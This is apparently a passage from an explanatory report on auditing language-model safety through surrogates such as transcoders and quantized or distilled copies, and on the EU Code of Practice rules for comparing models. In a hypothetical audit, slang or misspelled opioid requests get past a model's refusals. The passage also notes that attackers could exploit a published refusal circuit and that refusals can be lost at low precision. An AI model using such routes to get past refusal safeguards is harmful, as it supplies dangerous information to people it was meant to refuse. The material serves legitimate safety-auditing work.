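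Premise 5 is doubtful too. A model might deceive by combining general abilities, such as predicting what a reader believes and writing fluent false sentences, without a circuit specific to deception. Removing a known deception circuit may also fail to stop deception, because a backup pathway can take over. Researchers would need to test the original model's behavior to support this premise, and those tests would be evidence of safety even without the surrogate.

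Without these additions, the researchers can report only that they did not find the mechanism in the proxy, a result Barez and colleagues call "far from a useful guarantee".

### Matching the test to the claim

The four kinds of claim need different evidence.

| Claim about the original | Match required | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Some input produces the behavior | None | Send the input to the original |
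| The behavior occurs at a certain rate | A known difference between the two models' rates | Run both on a random sample of the audit's inputs, and again if the inputs change |
| The behavior never occurs | Same outputs on every input the claim covers | Prove the models equivalent there, and prove the claim for the surrogate |
| A certain mechanism produces the behavior | Same response to changes in that mechanism | Make matching interventions in both models |

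For an existence claim, a better surrogate only saves effort, because more of the inputs found with it will work on the original. If the original samples its answers, one try per input may not be enough. An auditor needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs 1% of the time.

An auditor can estimate the original's refusal rate by correcting the surrogate's rate with a sample of requests sent to both models. This is more precise than the bound that adds the disagreement rate to the surrogate's failure rate. Suppose the surrogate refuses 90% of 100,000 harmful requests, and the auditor also sends a random 1,000 of them to the original. In that sample, the surrogate refuses 3% that the original answers, and the original refuses 1% that the surrogate answers. The original refuses about 2 percentage points fewer, so she estimates its refusal rate at 88%. The margin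 of error is about 1.2 points, compared with 2 points if she had used only the original's 1,000 responses. The correction holds only for the kind of requests in the sample. If users start writing in another language, she needs a new paired sample in that language.

Agreement tests under distribution shift can show where a surrogate stops matching the original model, but only a proof can establish that a behavior never occurs. Such proofs are not yet possible for surrogates of language models, so an auditor should report what she tried and how often the same effort would have found a deliberately planted behavior.

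Claims about internals need interventions on the behavior in question, such as refusal, rather than on an easier one. Even careful explanations can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One study explained the learned algorithm in 2023, another offered a different account in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. These researchers studied the networks directly, so a surrogate would have added another source of error.

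### Confirming a refusal mechanism

Suppose the pharmacy chain switches to a chat model and gives the auditor the model's weights. She wants to know why the model refuses opioid requests from people without a prescription, so she trains a transcoder and draws attribution graphs for 50 refusals. In 44 of them, a feature that responds to opioid names contributes strongly to the refusal.

So far, she has a finding about the transcoder. Her hypothesis is that the same signal causes refusals in the original. If so, removing the feature's direction from the original's activations should reduce refusals of opioid requests, and adding it should make the model refuse ordinary questions. She writes these predictions down, then tests them on new messages. She runs the original without the transcoder and lets its attention respond normally, unlike in the graphs, which hold attention fixed. Suppose she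 gets these results:

| Change to the original's activations | Opioid requests refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 2% |
| Remove the feature's direction | 31% | 2% |
| Remove a random direction, with an equally large change | 95% | 2% |
| Add the feature's direction | 97% | 58% |

The random direction tests whether any change of that size would disrupt refusals. It has almost no effect, so she can conclude that the feature's direction is an important part of the refusal mechanism in the original. But the model still refuses 31% of opioid requests without that direction, so there must be at least one other route to refusal that the graphs did not identify.

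The auditor's label for the feature needs a separate test. Šekrst and Geld make this point about research on whether Claude recognizes that someone is testing it. Steering experiments and more realistic prompts changed an NLA-based measure as expected, but a state that tracks artificial-looking prompts would have responded the same way. The auditor should therefore try messages that distinguish the possible meanings, such as a history question that names an opioid and an illegitimate request that uses only slang. If the feature responds to the first and not the second, it detects drug names rather than improper requests.

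That result would suggest a weakness. She collects 300 requests that use slang or misspellings and barely activate the feature, and sends them to the unmodified original. It answers 12 of them. Those answers prove that the model can supply the information, even if her account of the transcoder is entirely wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers could use a published refusal circuit in the same way.

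She can report that one direction strongly affects refusals, that another route exists, and that 12 specific requests get past both, but not that the model refuses all other improper requests. If customers use a 4-bit copy, she has to repeat the tests on that copy, since refusals can change at low precision.

### Four policies for auditors and developers

The most cautious policy is to use surrogates only to generate hypotheses. The auditor then needs no preservation premise, because every conclusion rests on a test of the original. However, she needs access to the original, including its internals if the hypothesis concerns a mechanism. The work is also slow. Šekrst and Geld note that attribution graphs take a lot of human effort for each prompt, while a production model has millions of features and answers billions of requests a day. Most of the model will therefore remain unexamined under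 this policy.

Developers could reduce the problem by training the surrogate to correspond to the original, as with bridges or circuit distillation. Barez and colleagues consider interchange interventions one of the more promising options because researchers can use them both to test a surrogate and to train it. The auditor should keep some interventions out of training, since good results on the trained ones may not extend to others. If the developer also changes the original to make it easier to match, the result is a new model that needs its own safety tests. Barez and colleagues also suggest that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist inspection, so a correspondence that held at one point in training might not hold later.

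A developer can avoid the inference by deploying the model that the auditor examined. For a quantized model, this means testing the exact file, cache settings and software that users will have. This is practical for a company that runs its own model, but a company can't control how other people convert weights it has published.

As a compromise, researchers could audit both models. They could study the full-precision model's mechanisms in depth and give every released copy a shorter set of behavioral tests, using the same requests for each model so that they can count flips. The number of copies can be a problem, since five bit widths, three rounding methods and three cache settings already make 45 combinations. Short tests also miss rare failures, so this policy is better at detecting a general loss of refusals than a hidden trigger.

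### Rudin's argument for readable models

The best-known argument for deploying a readable model is in Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation model can't be completely faithful to the original, because it would then equal the original and nobody would need the original. An explanation that isn't completely faithful must be wrong for some inputs, and a reader who can't tell which ones can't fully trust either the explanation or the original.

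One of Rudin's examples concerns a claim about a model's internals. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Their model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that this does not show that COMPAS itself depends on race, because its scores appear to vary with age in a way that the simple model couldn't represent.

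An explanation can match every output of a model without being a copy of it. The single tree that Vidal and Ferry describe matches a whole random forest exactly but may be easier to read. The claim that a perfect explanation must equal the original is therefore too strong if taken literally. Rudin could still make her practical point, that the forest is then unnecessary and people should use the tree.

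A surrogate can support some claims even if it is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, an auditor can still use it to find a harmful prompt and then confirm the result on the original model. Rudin's objection is stronger against claims that the original model has no such failures, because an undetected failure may be among the inputs the surrogate gets wrong.

Whether to follow Rudin's advice depends on how well readable models perform. She disputes that they are usually less accurate, and her case is strongest for data with a modest number of meaningful variables, such as age and number of past offenses. Nobody has yet built a readable model that can replace a leading language model at an acceptable cost. Weight-sparse transformers need far more compute to run than dense models of similar ability, and the logic circuits built from DistilGPT2 often gave different outputs from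 the original model. For a narrow task such as sorting pharmacy messages, though, a developer should at least check whether a readable model works well enough.

### Licensing a surrogate

Scientists who design new materials have a similar problem. Testing a candidate catalyst in a laboratory is expensive, so they use a surrogate to predict which candidates will perform well. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) work out when scientists can rely on those predictions.

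An audit may use a surrogate's predictions to choose what to test next, but only real measurements may support its conclusions. This rule is provably safe however bad the surrogate is, because the surrogate's errors can waste experiments but can't corrupt the final result. Without the rule, an audit can fail completely. One search constructed to show this counts predictions as measurements and always certifies the worse of two candidates, without running any experiments.

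Average accuracy is a poor guide because a search relies on the surrogate's top choice, where overestimates are especially likely. Suppose a surrogate greatly overrates 1 candidate in 1,000. A check of random candidates would make it look 99.9% reliable. But a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated candidate, which may then rank first:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

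Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the candidates that the surrogate selects. The scientist repeatedly draws a pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to select one, and measures only that one. If 59 selections in a row turn out well, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such selections fail. In experiments with 432 fitted surrogates, rankings by a related audit measure closely matched rankings by actual search performance, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 given enough measurements. The correlation for R², a standard accuracy score, was as low as 0.33.

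When a surrogate passes, the result applies only to that trained surrogate and that distribution of candidates. If someone retrains the surrogate or the candidates change, the result no longer applies, and only new measurements can show whether the surrogate still passes.

The rule about selection applies well to safety audits: an auditor who uses a transcoder to choose which features to suppress should test its predictions for those features, since good average results on random features may hide errors in the ones she acts on. Ma and Zhao's result is also relevant. They show that a licensed surrogate can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to find *some* good candidate, but not the number needed to identify the best candidate on a fixed list if the candidates share no structure. Similarly, a surrogate can help an auditor find a harmful prompt with few tests on the original,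 but if the prompts on a list have nothing in common, she has to try each one on the original to show that they are all safe.

Other parts carry over less well. An attacker doesn't draw prompts from the distribution the license covers. Checking the surrogate's choices also reveals harmless prompts it wrongly flagged, but not harmful ones it ranked low. An audit by Ma and Zhao compares a random candidate with the surrogate's choice from a separate pool, which can expose some missed candidates. But a random sample would almost never include a trigger as rare as the staff code. Their framework also assumes that each candidate's true performance stays fixed, whereas developers often update the original model. A safety license should therefore expire when either model changes.

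### The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" models

EU rules already allow developers to rely partly on another model's assessment, under conditions set out in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

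The developer first needs a "safe reference model". It must have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the model, a condition the code treats as met if the developer built it, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as a reference without a full assessment under the code, so the audit premise is weaker than the name suggests.

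A second model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons, if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in safety measures, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

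The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in a report to the EU's AI Office. It then does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. It must still meet its other duties, including doing its own risk assessment. If the reference later no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

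The conditions do not mention quantization or distillation, so a developer has to decide case by case whether a quantized or distilled model meets them. An 8-bit copy of the developer's own fully assessed model is a good candidate, because 8-bit quantization usually changes benchmark scores and refusals little. A 4-bit copy will often meet the second condition as well, since lower precision rarely adds ability. But capability benchmarks don't reveal lost refusals or the return of unlearned knowledge. Published research makes both problems foreseeable, so a developer that hasn't tested for them has a weak case under the third condition.

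Published copies word the conditions differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, and omits architecture from the differences a developer must consider. Safety measures count in both versions, so the tests for refusals and unlearned knowledge matter in both.

The code compares single versions of models, so a result for an 8-bit copy does not cover a 4-bit one. It also counts widely used versions as part of the model whose risks the developer must assess, so a popular quantized copy released by the developer would probably need assessment even if the developer never claimed the exemption. The code does not bind volunteers who convert and upload published weights, because they are not signatories.

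A distilled student can qualify if it is less capable than its teacher, but the developer can't assume the student has inherited the teacher's refusals. If another company made the teacher, the developer may also know too little about it to use it as a reference. This is probably true of a developer that trained its student on answers from a competitor's closed model, without access to that model's weights or safety assessments.
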